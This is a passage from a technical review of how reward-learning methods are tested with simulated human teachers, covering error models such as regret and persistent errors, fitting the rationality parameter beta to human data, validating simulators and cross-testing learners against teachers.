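| Two-legged walker | Model's closest calls | 918 | 674 | 498 | 113 |

Targeted errors did much more harm than random errors on Cheetah, but no clear extra harm on the walker. These results are averages of five runs that varied widely. Across three tasks and eight kinds of targeted error, RIME scored lower with targeted errors than with random errors in 20 of 24 comparisons at the 10% level.

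Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that don't filter errors. RIME was the best of the four in 6% of cases on Cheetah, 37% on the two-legged walker and 44% on the four-legged one. Four equally good methods would each come first 25% of the time, so RIME did better than that on both walkers. On Cheetah, where it did worse, it had shown no advantage over PEBBLE even with the random errors it was built for.

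Another result shows why the error rate is a poor summary of a teacher. Li and colleagues had a small vision-language model, Qwen 2.5 VL 7B, compare images of a pole balanced on a cart. It got 45.8% of the answers wrong, and the agent trained on them scored −201. An agent trained on answers with the same share of random errors scored −2,237. The model had mostly confused nearly identical images, which does little harm to training.

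### Copying the settings to another kind of feedback

Researchers still use B-Pref's teachers. Cao and colleagues took two of them for their button-pressing test in 2025, and *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* adapted all five flaws in July 2026. Its simulated users label single clips as good or bad. Each user gives a clip a score S between 0 and 1 and calls it good if S is above 0.5. The adapted version of Stoc is

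P(good) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(S − 0.5)))

with β = 1 at the lower of two noise levels. Since S − 0.5 never exceeds 0.5, even a perfect clip gets the label "good" only 62% of the time, and the worst possible clip gets it 38% of the time. In B-Pref's walking tasks, the same β produced nearly error-free answers on clear cases, because returns there can differ by up to 50 points. The experimenters kept the number, but the change of scale turned a mildly noisy teacher into one that answers almost at random.

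They also picked one of the five flaws at random for each label. The near-random flaw affected about a fifth of the labels and changed at least 38% of those, or 7.6% of all labels. The lower noise level altered 16% of labels in total, so nearly half of the changes came from this one flaw. Because the flaw varies from label to label, no user is consistently short-sighted. The adapted skip flaw drops labels at random instead of dropping those for poor clips, so the learner gets fewer labels but not a biased selection. The new method did well at both noise levels, which is evidence that it can handle unreliable labels from each user, but not that it can handle users with lasting biases.

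### A teacher that judges decisions

The regret preference model replaces the quantity judged. Knox and colleagues define the regret of a clip as the total reward that its actions give up compared with the best available ones:

regret(clip) = Σ [V\*(s_t) − Q\*(s_t, a_t)]

V\*(s) is the reward that an optimal agent can still expect from state s. Q\*(s, a) is what it can expect if it first takes action a and then acts optimally. The teacher prefers the clip with less regret:

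P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret_B − regret_A)))

If actions always have the same result, the regret of a clip simplifies to V\*(start) − (partial return + V\*(end)). Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, and two clips start six steps away. The agent takes two steps towards the goal in clip A and two steps away from it in clip B. Both partial returns are −2, so a Bradley–Terry teacher picks each clip half the time. The regret of A is −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0, and that of B is −6 − (−2 − 8) = 4, so the regret teacher picks A 98% of the time.

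In another example from the paper, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In a second clip, a car escapes the wall with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because it leaves out the crash, but the second has less regret. Knox and colleagues found that regret also predicted people's choices better than partial return did.

Regret and partial return give the same answers when two clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and contain no chance events. If an experimenter compares whole episodes from a fixed starting point in a task without chance events, a regret-based teacher therefore behaves like the Bradley–Terry teacher the learner already assumes, and doesn't test that assumption.

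A flexible learner can also fit a regret teacher's answers exactly, because negative regret is a sum over steps and the learner can treat Q\* − V\* as the reward. An agent that maximises this reward acts optimally, since it is zero for the best actions and negative for all others. However, comparisons between clips of equal length leave open an unknown constant added to the reward at each step, and this constant can still teach the agent to avoid the goal. A regret teacher is therefore most revealing in tasks whose length the agent can influence, or with a learner that has too few reward features to represent Q\* − V\*.

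Computing V\* requires solving the task under the ground-truth reward. This is easy in a small grid, but in a robot simulation the experimenter has to approximate V\* with a well-trained agent. The formula assumes that people recognise optimal behaviour. To simulate a novice, the experimenter could compute the values for a mediocre policy instead.

### A teacher with limited control

For demonstrations, the experimenter can change the choice set and keep the choice formula. They list the possible movements, delete those unavailable to the teacher, and apply the Boltzmann formula to the rest. Jonnavittula and Losey did this in four simulated tasks. They simulated the person who sees only part of the map, the one who can steer only one car at a time, and people who balance a pole or land a spacecraft but cannot change their input quickly.

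The experiments included a reference learner that knows exactly which movements the person could make. Other tests would benefit from including one, because if even this learner fails, the demonstrations contain too little information and the test can't show the effect of assuming the wrong set of movements.

Their own learner does not know the choice set. It compares each demonstration with noisier or simpler versions that it generates itself, including some in which the person holds the joystick nearly still, which is close to how the slow-reacting pilots behave. Those two teachers break the standard learner's assumption but partly fit the new learner's, so they are a stricter test of the standard learner than of the new one. The person with limited sight is a fairer test because none of the generated versions directly represents limited sight.

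Jonnavittula and Losey also limited how well real people could control a robot. Ten participants steered a robot arm by joystick. In one task, sideways movement also tilted a cup, and in another the experimenters added noise to the arm's motion. Given three to five demonstrations per task, the new learner estimated the reward more accurately than the two alternatives and had a smaller performance loss. Researchers can make a simulated limit less arbitrary by copying it from the controls that people will use.

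A learner cannot rely on demonstrations to show it everything a person can do. Suppose someone can either tilt a cup or turn it over, values tilting it 1 point more than turning it over, and has β = 5. The probability that they turn it over at least once in 50 demonstrations is only 29%.

### A teacher that repeats its errors

Boltzmann-rational people make a fresh error each time. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, propose a model of people whose errors persist. It applies the exponential formula once, to the choice of a whole policy π:

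P(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π))

J(π) is the expected return of the policy. In their example, a person can walk to work by three routes. B is the shortest, but the person takes A four days in a row. A Boltzmann model given the person's reward still predicts B for the fifth day, because it treats each day's choice as independent. The new model infers that the person has settled on a policy that includes A, and predicts A.

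To use this as a simulated teacher, the experimenter draws one policy per simulated person and keeps it for the whole session. Suppose one option is better by 1 and β = 1, so the teacher picks the worse option 27% of the time. If errors are independent, the majority of 15 answers is wrong in 2.7% of runs. If each teacher instead settles on one option at the start, all 15 answers are wrong in 27% of runs, and in those runs a learner that assumes independence becomes more than 99.999% sure of the wrong reward. Both teachers have the same average error rate, so an experimenter who checks only that rate would not notice the difference.

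For larger tasks, Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that turns a random vector into a policy, so that each vector stands for one person. They also use a simpler method in a small grid world, where an agent carries apples around an obstacle. Each simulated person has a usual route around the obstacle and takes it with a fixed probability between 50% and 100%. A designer can raise this probability to test how much persistence a learner can handle.

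There is evidence that real errors persist. In recordings of people playing the cooking game Overcooked, the Boltzmann-rational model predicted the next action no better than random guessing in any of the three kitchens. The policy model did nearly as well as a model trained on many other recordings. The experiment tested prediction with a known reward, and the authors left the effect on reward learning to future work.

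### False beliefs and changing standards

A teacher with false beliefs plans with a model of the robot that differs from how the robot moves. Suppose a person wants the arm to stay 15 cm from a laptop and believes the arm stops at once, but it coasts for 10 cm after they press stop. They press stop at 15 cm, and the arm comes to rest 5 cm from the laptop. A learner that assumes the person's beliefs are correct infers that 5 cm was acceptable. More presses like this strengthen that false conclusion.

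Such false beliefs may have no effect on comparisons. A teacher that adds up the rewards in two finished clips does not need to predict anything. The regret teacher does, because V\* depends on what can happen next. If it overestimates a car's brakes, it assigns little regret to the clip that ends just before the wall. An experimenter who wants to test false beliefs with comparisons should therefore give those beliefs to a regret teacher.

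Changing standards also depend on the kind of feedback. One simple teacher calls a clip good if its return R exceeds a standard m, and then moves the standard towards what it has just seen:

new m = 0.9 · m + 0.1 · R

If the teacher's standard, m, starts at 0, the teacher accepts a clip worth 5. After twenty clips worth 10 each, m has risen to 8.8 and the teacher rejects the clip worth 5. This imitates the rising expectations that Ji and Chen suspected in their raters. In a comparison, the teacher judges both clips against the same standard, so m cancels out of the difference in value. To make comparisons change over time, the experimenter has to change either the reward weights or a threshold like the one B-Pref uses for ties during the session.

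### Keeping the teachers out of the design

A simulated teacher that breaks an important assumption is still not a held-out test if the developers have already adapted the method to it. It is safest for developers to write down the held-out teachers, their settings and the measure of success before tuning begins. They then tune with a separate set of teachers and run the held-out ones at the end. If they change the method after seeing those results, those teachers no longer count as held out, and the next version needs new ones.

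The simulated teachers used for tuning and those used for testing should make different kinds of errors. Tuning a method on 10% random reversals and testing it on 30% changes only the size of the error, as does tuning with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and testing with γ = 0.8. If the developers tuned on random errors and short-sightedness, they could reserve limited control and persistent errors for testing.

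It also helps if someone other than the method's developers writes the simulated teachers. The developers know what the method can handle and may unintentionally give the teachers similar flaws, as the slow-reacting pilots illustrate. Weather researchers divide the work between two centres for the same reason. The outside author needs to know the task and the form of feedback, but not how the learner corrects for errors.

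Some teachers should stay secret until the method is final. Their author can run them on a server that returns their answers but not their formulas, and can publish a cryptographic hash of the code beforehand to prove that nobody changed it. The secrecy lasts only one round of testing, because developers can adapt to a teacher once its formula is public. A benchmark can delay that adaptation by randomly choosing new flaws, and how strong they are, for each test.

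Experimenters should not tune the simulated teachers against the method either. Li and colleagues combined two kinds of targeted error, using several mixing weights depending on the task and noise level. An experimenter who tries many weights and reports only the most harmful one will make almost any learner look fragile.

Before the test, the experimenter should check that each teacher differs from the learner's model on the chosen clips. They can fit the learner's formula to a large number of the teacher's answers and count the pairs on which the two still favour different clips. If there are hardly any, the teacher fits the learner's model too closely to count as held out. The experimenter can also add a control teacher that makes the same share of errors at random, as Li and colleagues did. This separates the effect of where the errors fall from the effect of how many there are.

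### Are invented teachers arbitrary?

Even if nobody behaves exactly like the simulated teacher, the experimenter needs a reason to think that people might behave similarly, such as a limit of the controls or a pattern in recorded behaviour. Otherwise, a learner's failure may not reflect anything that would happen with people. For example, a teacher that always prefers the worse clip will defeat every learner that expects honest answers. The informed reference learner guards against only part of this problem. It would not rule out this teacher, because a learner that knows about the reversal would easily recover the reward.

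A simulated teacher that matches the learner's assumptions is also invented. No real person answers every question with β = 1, independent errors and a perfect memory of the clip. Testing with this teacher alone is still an arbitrary choice, and it favours the learner.

The objection is strongest against average scores, because they depend on which teachers are included. Cheng and colleagues average their results over Oracle, Equal, Skip and Myopic, and a different selection would produce a different average. Adding three more easy teachers could make a fragile method look robust. Reporting a separate score for each teacher avoids this problem. Increasing each flaw step by step and reporting where the learner starts to fail is even more useful. Researchers can later compare a result such as "the robot chooses the wrong route once people repeat 80% of their errors" with real behaviour. They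 would need people's recorded answers for this, because how often people repeat their errors cannot be learned from an invented teacher.

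## Building simulated teachers from human data

An experimenter can copy a simulated teacher's flaws from people instead of inventing them. A *data-derived teacher* is a simulated teacher that either is fitted to feedback from real people or replays it. The table lists the options by how much human feedback they need.

| Teacher | Human feedback needed | Remaining assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann formula with a fitted β | A few dozen answers about a known reward | People follow the formula in every respect except the value of β. |
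| Flexible choice model | Hundreds or thousands of recorded answers | The model's inputs cover what influenced people, and new clips resemble the recorded ones. |
| Replayed answers | A recorded answer to every question the learner may ask | The recorded people, clips and interface resemble those of the intended use. |

### Fitting β to answers about a known reward

The simplest option is to change only β. The Boltzmann formula contains only the product of β and the rewards, so a person's answers cannot determine β while the reward is unknown. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that estimating β requires a calibration reward, a reward function that the experimenter knows and asks the person to follow.

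Suppose a person answers 20 comparisons in which one clip is better by 1, and picks the better clip 16 times. The β that makes these answers most probable is ln(16/4), or 1.39. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.5, so the person's true rate of picking the better clip could be from 57% to 92%. Demonstrations give a tighter estimate because each one contains many moves.

Other assumptions can replace a calibration reward. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) estimates the reward and people's reliability together. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that reliability depends on known characteristics of the person. It also fixes the weight of one term in the reliability formula at 1, which sets the scale that a calibration reward would otherwise provide.

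A single β also implies that a person is equally reliable on every question. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) instead lets β change from one answer to the next.

### What a fitted β can absorb

Ghosal and colleagues measured how much calibrating β helps. They gave the fitted β to the learner rather than a simulated teacher, but their results also show how well one number can summarise a biased person's behaviour.

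The task was a 10-by-10 grid with tiles of four colours, and the reward depended on the tile's colour. A simulated person gave five pieces of feedback about each of four known rewards. The experimenters fitted β to these 20 pieces, and the learner then inferred a new reward from five more. They compared this "Fitted" learner with a "Default" learner that assumed β = 1 and an "Oracle" that knew exactly how the person chose. They scored each learner by its performance loss, scaled so that 0 means acting as well as if it knew the true reward and 1 means acting at random.

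When the simulated people were Boltzmann-rational, Fitted did about as well as Oracle. Default did much worse with people whose β was well below 1.

The next test used three of the biases from Chan and colleagues' list: myopia, the extremal bias (caring about the best moment instead of the total) and optimism or pessimism. These simulated people applied the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 to distorted values. Default therefore had the right β but the wrong values, and Fitted could only compensate by changing β. With demonstrations, fitting β reduced the loss under myopia and the extremal bias, though often by much less than knowing the bias would have. For a person with both biases, the loss was 0.37 for Default, 0.11 for Fitted and 0.05 for Oracle. Fitting β did not help with optimism. When myopic people gave comparisons instead of demonstrations, fitting β helped over a narrower range of discounts,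 and when they gave stops, it made little difference.

To find out why optimism was different, Ghosal and colleagues fitted β separately for many rewards. They got nearly the same β each time under myopia, so a β fitted on the calibration rewards also worked for a new reward. β varied more under optimism. With very strong optimism or pessimism, no combination of β and reward came close to matching the person's behaviour.

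A stable β and a close fit do not guarantee that Fitted will do as well as Oracle. With a discount of 0.1, the short-sighted person's behaviour met both conditions, but Fitted still did worse. This person looked ahead so little that all candidate rewards explained the behaviour about equally well.

An experimenter can run part of this check by fitting β separately for each calibration reward. If the estimates differ by more than chance would explain, a Boltzmann teacher with one β will misrepresent the person being simulated on new rewards.

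### Why a low guess is safer, and when it is not

Ghosal and colleagues recommend underestimating β rather than overestimating it when its value is uncertain. A higher assumed β makes a single mistake count more against the true reward. If a person picks the clip whose true reward is lower by 1, that choice has a probability of 27% under the true reward at β = 1 but 0.005% at β = 10.

The advice also depends on a low β doing little harm when the person makes no errors. Ghosal and colleagues state that the true reward is then a maximum likelihood estimate whatever β the learner assumes, but this is too strong. If the true reward scores clip A 1 point above clip B and another candidate scores it 2 points above, a choice of A favours the other candidate. It is still true for comparisons that an error-free answer never favours a candidate over the true reward if that candidate ranks the two clips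 in the wrong order. In the simulations, guessing β too low hardly affected the performance loss, although the learned reward values were further from the true ones.

A low guess is usually the safer mistake for a simulated teacher too, since an overly reliable teacher makes the test too easy.

The advice covers how to interpret answers. A learner that chooses its own questions also uses β to decide what to ask, and a low guess can make those choices worse. In one experiment, the simulated person was very reliable in comparisons (β = 10), less reliable with stops (β = 1) and poor at demonstrations (β = 0.1). Ghosal and colleagues gave the learner either the correct values or β = 1 for all three types of feedback, and varied this separately for choosing questions and for interpreting answers. The correct values mattered most for choosing questions, because a learner that assumed β = 1 underestimated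 how much it could gain from comparisons.

In another experiment, the learner's default was β = 10, while the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops. Here the correct values mattered more for interpreting feedback than for choosing which type to request. Even with the wrong β, the learner reasonably requested mainly demonstrations, but it then gave them too much weight.

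Even when a person is equally reliable with every kind of feedback, β affects which kind is best. Demonstrations gave the learner more information when β was high, and comparisons gave more when it was low. An unreliable person who can demonstrate anything will often do something uninformative, whereas a comparison limits them to two options that the learner has picked.

### Seven people in the same grid

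Ghosal and colleagues then repeated the test with seven people aged 21 to 58. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. They fitted β to a person's feedback on four of the rewards and tested the learner on the fifth, for a total of 35 trials.

The demonstrations were deliberately hard. The grid advanced six steps per second, and the marker kept sliding if the person did not press a key. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and saw how many steps of each path fell on each colour. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) and learning with a free choice between the two kinds of feedback (p = 0.0001). It made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost without error.

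This is useful evidence that β should depend on the kind of feedback. The p-values probably overstate its strength if the test treated all 35 trials as independent, because trials from the same person tend to be alike. The study also provides little evidence about how reliable people are in ordinary comparisons, because the screen showed the rewards beside the step counts, so participants could calculate each path's return instead of judging it.

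### Fitting a choice model to recorded feedback

A more flexible model lets the data decide what people respond to. Knox and colleagues fitted one to comparisons from a delivery game. For clips A and B, it is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁·ΔS + w₂·ΔR + w₃·ΔE)))

ΔR is the difference in partial return. ΔS and ΔE are the differences in the value of the starting and final positions, where a position's value is the reward an optimal player could still collect from there. With w₁ and w₃ at zero, this is the partial-return formula. With weights in the ratio −1 : 1 : 1, it is the regret preference model for a game without chance events. The fitted weights were −0.18 for ΔS, 0.34 for ΔR and 0.32 for ΔE, so people gave the final position almost as much weight as the partial return, but the starting position only about half as much.

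A simulated teacher can use these weights to choose between clips. In the earlier example of two clips that start six steps from a goal, this fitted teacher has a 78% chance of picking the clip that moves closer, compared with 50% for a partial-return teacher and 98% for a regret teacher.

A neural network can pick up patterns that a formula with three weights cannot express. For demonstrations, the counterpart is a policy trained to imitate people, such as the one Hong and colleagues cloned from ten players. The disadvantage, as Balog and Zhai (2025) describe in *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, is that the models that predict users most accurately are often hard to interpret and adjust. An experimenter can reduce w₃ step by step in the three-weight model to see when the learner starts to fail, but a network has no such setting.

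Recorded feedback also has gaps. Balog and Zhai (2024) warn in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* that users of recommender systems do not rate items at random and that a simulator built on their ratings can reinforce the resulting bias. A teacher fitted to a robot's logs has the same weakness if people gave feedback only when something annoyed them.

### Replaying recorded answers

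Replay uses recorded human answers instead of a formula. When the learner asks about two clips, the program looks up what a person said about them. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a learner on simulated walking and hopping with human answers that another group had published in 2023. For four robot-arm tasks, it adds new answers from four people without a robotics background. Averaged over seven datasets, the learner scored 78.6 with a scripted teacher and 75.5 with human answers. The drop was larger on one of the walking datasets, from 108.1 to 90.8.

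Even a small task has more possible questions than people can answer. Knox and colleagues' game is played on a 10-by-10 grid, and its three-step clips form nearly 30 million pairs. The recorded answers cover 1,245 of them, or about one in 24,000. When these answers are replayed to a learner that selects its own questions, it can choose only among the recorded pairs, so replay is a poor test of how well it selects them. Replay is also unsuitable for stops and corrections, because people give them in response to what the robot is doing. If a new learner moves the robot's arm differently, nobody knows when the recorded person would have pressed the stop button.

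### Assigning people a reward

A learner's score is still hard to interpret when the simulated teacher replays people's recorded answers. If the learner scores worse with people than with a scripted teacher, the people may have made errors, or they may have wanted something that the task's score ignores, such as a more natural gait.

Experimenters can avoid this ambiguity by telling people what to want. Knox and colleagues describe a common design in which participants learn a measure of success and give feedback to a learner that has no access to it, and the experimenters then use that measure to score the result. In the delivery game, participants learned the rewards as dollar amounts. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) uses the same idea for booking flights. One participant received invented flight preferences and pretended to hold them, while another played the assistant.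 Participants earned a bonus of 20 cents for every 25 points.

The experimenter then has a ground-truth reward and real human answers about it, which also makes calibration possible. But the setup is less realistic because participants work towards someone else's goal. Some of their errors come from misreading or forgetting the instructions, and their own wishes may influence their answers. Someone who actually wants a robot to clear the table has no list of rewards to consult and may not have decided how much a spill matters. Ghosal and colleagues list the need to get a person to adopt a given reward among the limitations of their method.

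Screening participants makes the data even less realistic. Knox and colleagues collected answers from 143 people and kept those of 50. They removed 58 people for poor results on a comprehension test and another 35 for preferring a clip in which the van hits a sheep. Screening makes sense for finding out which formula attentive people follow, but the remaining answers give a simulated teacher no examples of people preferring the sheep collision, a mistake that a robot's owner might make.

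The interface can also push people towards the learner's formula. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, showed one group each clip's partial return, a second group its regret and a third group neither. They did not tell anyone to use the numbers, but each group that saw a number gave answers closer to the matching formula than the third group did. In other experiments, training people to judge by partial return changed their answers even in a different game, and rewording the question sometimes had an effect. Cao and colleagues' volunteers saw each clip's total reward, so a teacher fitted to their answers would resemble the partial-return formula partly because of the display.

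### The circle that remains

Human data does not by itself make a test independent of the learner. A Boltzmann teacher with a fitted β is still Boltzmann-rational, so testing a Boltzmann learner with it can reveal only the effect of a wrong β. If the developer gives the learner the same fitted β, the teacher matches the learner's model of people exactly, even though β was fitted to human data.

Fitting a teacher to human data can also turn a consistent preference into random error. Suppose an experimenter assigns a reward that depends only on a robot arm's distance from a laptop, but people also dislike the sound of the motor. In every pair, one clip is better by 2 on distance. In half of the pairs, that clip is also loud, which lowers its value to people by 3. With β = 1, people pick that clip 88% of the time when it is quiet and 27% of the time when it is loud, or 57% overall. An experimenter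 who fits β using distance alone gets 0.15. This teacher answers almost at random, and a learner tested with it never encounters the dislike of the motor's sound.

A neural network that receives only the learner's features has the same blind spot. Copying the learner's architecture adds others. For instance, a network that scores each moment separately and adds up the scores cannot represent a person for whom two collisions are far more than twice as bad as one.

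Experimenters can reduce this overlap by fitting a different class of model for the teacher, with richer inputs. If the learner adds up rewards step by step, the teacher can judge each clip as a whole, for example with decision trees that use the number of collisions, the highest speed and the noise level. The teacher could also use a model in which the reward at one moment depends on earlier moments, a type that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trace to a 2023 paper.

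Splitting the data by person and by task prevents a more obvious overlap. Developers should tune the learner on feedback from some people, fit the teacher to feedback from others and validate it on people who contributed to neither. They should split the tasks the same way. Ghosal and colleagues held out one reward at a time but fitted β to the same person in the same kind of grid. Their study shows that a person's β carries over to a new reward, but it does not test whether β carries over to another person or task.

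Using feedback that people gave before the learner existed also helps, because the learner cannot have influenced which questions they answered. If a learner avoids asking people to compare nearly equal options, its records contain few of those comparisons, and a teacher fitted to the records must extrapolate how people answer them. Older datasets can still favour a particular assumption. For example, Knox and colleagues collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help the partial-return learner.

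### Checking a teacher against people

The most direct check is the probability the teacher assigns to answers from people left out of the data used to build it. The usual measure is log loss, averaged here over people's answers, and a coin flip scores 0.693. In cross-validation on the delivery comparisons, the partial-return formula scored 0.620, the regret formula 0.573 and the three-weight model 0.548. A loss of 0.548 means the model typically gave the actual answer a probability of about 58%, so even the best model left much of people's behaviour unexplained. The score does not show whether the rest was random or followed a pattern the model lacks.

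Log loss on single answers also cannot distinguish a teacher that repeats its errors from one that errs at the same rate but independently each time. The experimenter can find out which teacher is closer to people by asking people the same question twice. With an error rate of 27%, a teacher that errs independently gives the same answer both times in 61% of cases, while one that repeats its errors always does.

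The experimenter should therefore compare patterns of error as well. Useful measures include the error rate at each difference in value, the error rate for events early and late in a clip, and how often people repeat or reverse an answer. These comparisons require a known reward, because without one the experimenter can't tell which answers were errors.

A simulated teacher used to test learners also has to rank them in the same order as people do. Balog and Zhai point out in their 2024 book that a simulator can be useful for comparing systems even if its absolute scores are inaccurate. But agreement on the order of a few learners is weak evidence. With four learners, a random ranking orders at least five of the six pairs correctly one time in six.

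The book also describes a check that takes less work and uses two systems, one already known to be better than the other. In reward learning, these could be the same learner with 10 answers and with 200. If a teacher repeatedly ranks the version with 10 answers higher, the teacher is probably flawed.

### Validation scores that miss planted faults

A teacher can pass such checks and still be faulty. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested the scores that researchers use to validate simulated users. The study's simulated users are language models that talk to software agents, which build things like web apps, games and design files. Each simulated user follows a profile drawn from a real person's session.

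Zhou and colleagues planted ten faults in a simulated user, one at a time, and compared each faulty version with an unmodified one on the same sessions. The faults included pursuing a different goal, dropping requirements, stopping early, approving broken work and favouring one agent. A set of scores counted as detecting a fault if at least one of its measures reliably fell. Two existing sets, SimulatorArena and SWE-Together, detected six faults each, and a third, VISTA, detected five.

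None of the three detected the favouritism, although it changed the agents' scores and ranks. The three combined scores were even higher for users who approved broken work than for unmodified users. These faults are among the worst to miss when comparing agents.

Two errors can also cancel out. The unmodified simulated users wrote more messages than real people did. Cutting their sessions short made them closer in length to real ones, so some measures of realism rose even though the users were leaving too early.

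Zhou and colleagues' own set of scores caught all ten faults, but they developed it in response to the gaps they had found, so these faults were not a held-out test. Catching a fault on average is also easier than recognising it in a single session. At a threshold that let through 5% of the sessions with faults in the user's goals, requirements or manner, their best measure kept only 10% of the unmodified sessions.

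They then applied their scores to six simulators. No simulator was best at all three of ranking agents, matching the behaviour of users as a group, and matching individual users. The simulator that came closest to real users as a group had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the reference ranking of nine agents, compared with 0.67 for SimulatorArena's simulator, where 1 is perfect agreement. The reference ranking was not fully independent, because the same language model had labelled the reactions of both real and simulated users.

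The users in Zhou and colleagues' study hold long conversations and have no numerical reward, whereas a robot's teacher might only click on one of two clips. The study's counts therefore do not show how often a validation score for reward learning would miss a fault.

Their method still applies to teachers built from human data. An experimenter can copy such a teacher and give each copy a different fault, so that one ignores the first half of each clip, another repeats its errors and a third favours clips from one learner. If the validation score does not drop for a faulty copy, it cannot rule out the same fault in the original.

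## Running every learner against every teacher

An experimenter who has several simulated teachers, some invented and some fitted to people, can test every learner with every teacher. The results form a table with learners as rows and teachers as columns, and each cell gives the learner's performance loss with that teacher. If every learner has a matching teacher and both are listed in the same order, the matching pairs lie on the diagonal. A paper that tests its method only with a matching teacher reports a single diagonal cell. If a paper compares two human models by testing each on answers generated from that same model, it fills only the two diagonal cells of a two-by-two table.

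### Two learners and two teachers

The delivery robot example shows what we can miss by leaving cells empty. The robot's true collision penalty is again 2, and in every clip the collisions come early and the progress comes late. One teacher weights the whole clip evenly, and the other, the forgetful one, gives early events half their weight.

The first learner assumes that people weight all events evenly, so it leaves the apparent collision penalty unchanged. It infers a penalty of 2 from the even teacher and 1 from the forgetful one. The second learner assumes that people give early events half weight, so it doubles the apparent penalty. It infers 4 from the even teacher and 2 from the forgetful one.

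The robot then decides whether to take each of two options. The first is the earlier shortcut, which brings 1.5 units of extra progress for one collision and is worth −0.5. The second brings 3 units for one collision, so it is worth +1 and the robot should take it.

| | Even teacher | Teacher that halves early events |
|---|---|---|
| Learner that assumes even weighting | Penalty 2, both decisions right | Penalty 1, takes the bad shortcut |
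| Learner that assumes halving | Penalty 4, refuses the good shortcut | Penalty 2, both decisions right |

Choosing the wrong learner loses 0.5 points in one case and 1 point in the other. The diagonal cells don't show this, because both are perfect and give no reason to prefer either learner. Testing the learners on new answers of the same kind would not distinguish them either, since each fits both teachers perfectly.

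The full table also leaves open which learner suits people, but it shows what to find out about them. Suppose people multiply early events by a weight w. The first learner then infers a penalty of 2w, and the second infers 4w. A learner gets both decisions right if its penalty is between 1.5 and 3. This happens for the first learner when w is between 0.75 and 1.5, and for the second when w is between 0.375 and 0.75. The experimenter therefore needs to find out whether people's w is above or below 0.75.

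Each teacher in this table matches one of the learners, which gives that learner an advantage in that teacher's column. A fairer table would also include teachers that match none of the learners.

### Comparing within a column

Teachers differ in how much their answers reveal, and some biased teachers reveal more than rational ones do. A learner's scores across teachers therefore depend both on how wrong its human model is for each teacher and on how informative that teacher's answers are.

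For example, the learner that assumed β = 5 and asked three questions almost never settled on the wrong reward with a matching teacher, but did so in 18% of runs with a β = 1 teacher. This increase along the row comes entirely from the teacher's noisier answers, not from the learner's wrong β. A learner that knew the true β would also side with the majority of the three answers, so it would pick the wrong reward just as often. The wrong β did make the learner overconfident, but this score doesn't measure confidence.

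To separate the two effects, the experimenter can add a *reference learner* to each column. It is told the teacher's true formula but not the reward, and otherwise it uses the same questions, answers, features and learning algorithm as the learner under test. The number to report is then

excess loss = loss of the learner − loss of the reference learner

The excess loss is zero in the three-question example. Baur and colleagues' test with a teacher at β = 0.01 did not include this comparison.

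If the teacher matches the model that one of the learners assumes, that learner is the reference. For other simulated teachers, the experimenter can build a reference learner by putting the teacher's formula, or the probabilities from a fitted network, into Bayes' rule. Replayed human answers have no known formula, so the experimenter can only compare the learners in that column with each other.

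A reference learner can also fail. In 2022, Knox and colleagues tested learners in small grids with risky cells that gave a large gain or a large loss with equal probability. Where the outcomes were +1,000 and −50, the partial-return learner found a near-optimal policy in none of ten grids, even with 3,000 comparisons from its matching teacher. The regret learner found one in all ten with its matching teacher. With stakes this high, the partial-return teacher hardly ever errs, so its answers reveal as little as those of the error-free teacher in the earlier choice between a safe and a risky action. If another learner also failed with this teacher, the experimenter could not attribute the failure to that learner's human model.

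### The worst column

Besides a score for each teacher, it helps to report each learner's result with the teacher it does worst with. Noise tends to make the worst of many results look worse than it is. If a learner's true loss is 10 points with each of ten teachers, and each measurement has a standard error of 3, the worst of the ten measurements will be about 14.6 on average. Rerunning the learner with that teacher on new random seeds, and reporting the second result, removes this bias.

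A change in the ranking is worth reporting separately. If learner A beats learner B with five teachers but loses with the sixth, the sixth is the most useful column in the table, because it shows that the choice between A and B depends on whether people behave like that teacher.

Every learner in a column should get the same questions. This is impossible when learners choose their own, so the experimenter can fill in the table twice, once with a fixed list of questions and once letting each learner choose. In the first table, differences within a column come from how the learners interpret the answers. In the second, they also come from which questions the learners ask.

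Tuning each learner with its matching teacher would also flatter the diagonal, so all the learners should share a separate set of tuning teachers.

### Partial return and regret in 100 grids

Knox and colleagues' 2022 paper contains both a diagonal comparison and the full table. They generated 100 variants of their delivery game, with different sizes, obstacles and rewards. In each variant, a partial-return teacher and a regret teacher answered questions about the same pairs of three-step clips. For the diagonal comparison, each learner then learned from its own teacher's answers. A policy scored 0 if it did as well as random moves and 1 if it was optimal, and any score above 0.9 counted as near-optimal.

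| Answers | Near-optimal, partial return | Near-optimal, regret |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41 of 100 | 51 of 100 |
| 30 | 73 of 100 | 83 of 100 |
| 300 | 86 of 100 | 97 of 100 |
| 3,000 | 91 of 100 | 96 of 100 |

This compares two diagonal cells. Knox and colleagues describe it as a test of how well each model could perform if people followed it perfectly. The comparison is relevant to which kind of answer one would want people to give, since regret-based answers were easier to learn from. It doesn't show which learner does better with the answers people actually give.

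In an appendix, they also gave each learner the other teacher's answers. Each learner did best with its own teacher, and the regret pair did best of all. Of the two mismatched pairs, the partial-return learner with the regret teacher did better. Together, these results give the order of all four cells:

| | Partial-return teacher | Regret teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Partial-return learner | 2nd | 3rd |
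| Regret learner | 4th | 1st |

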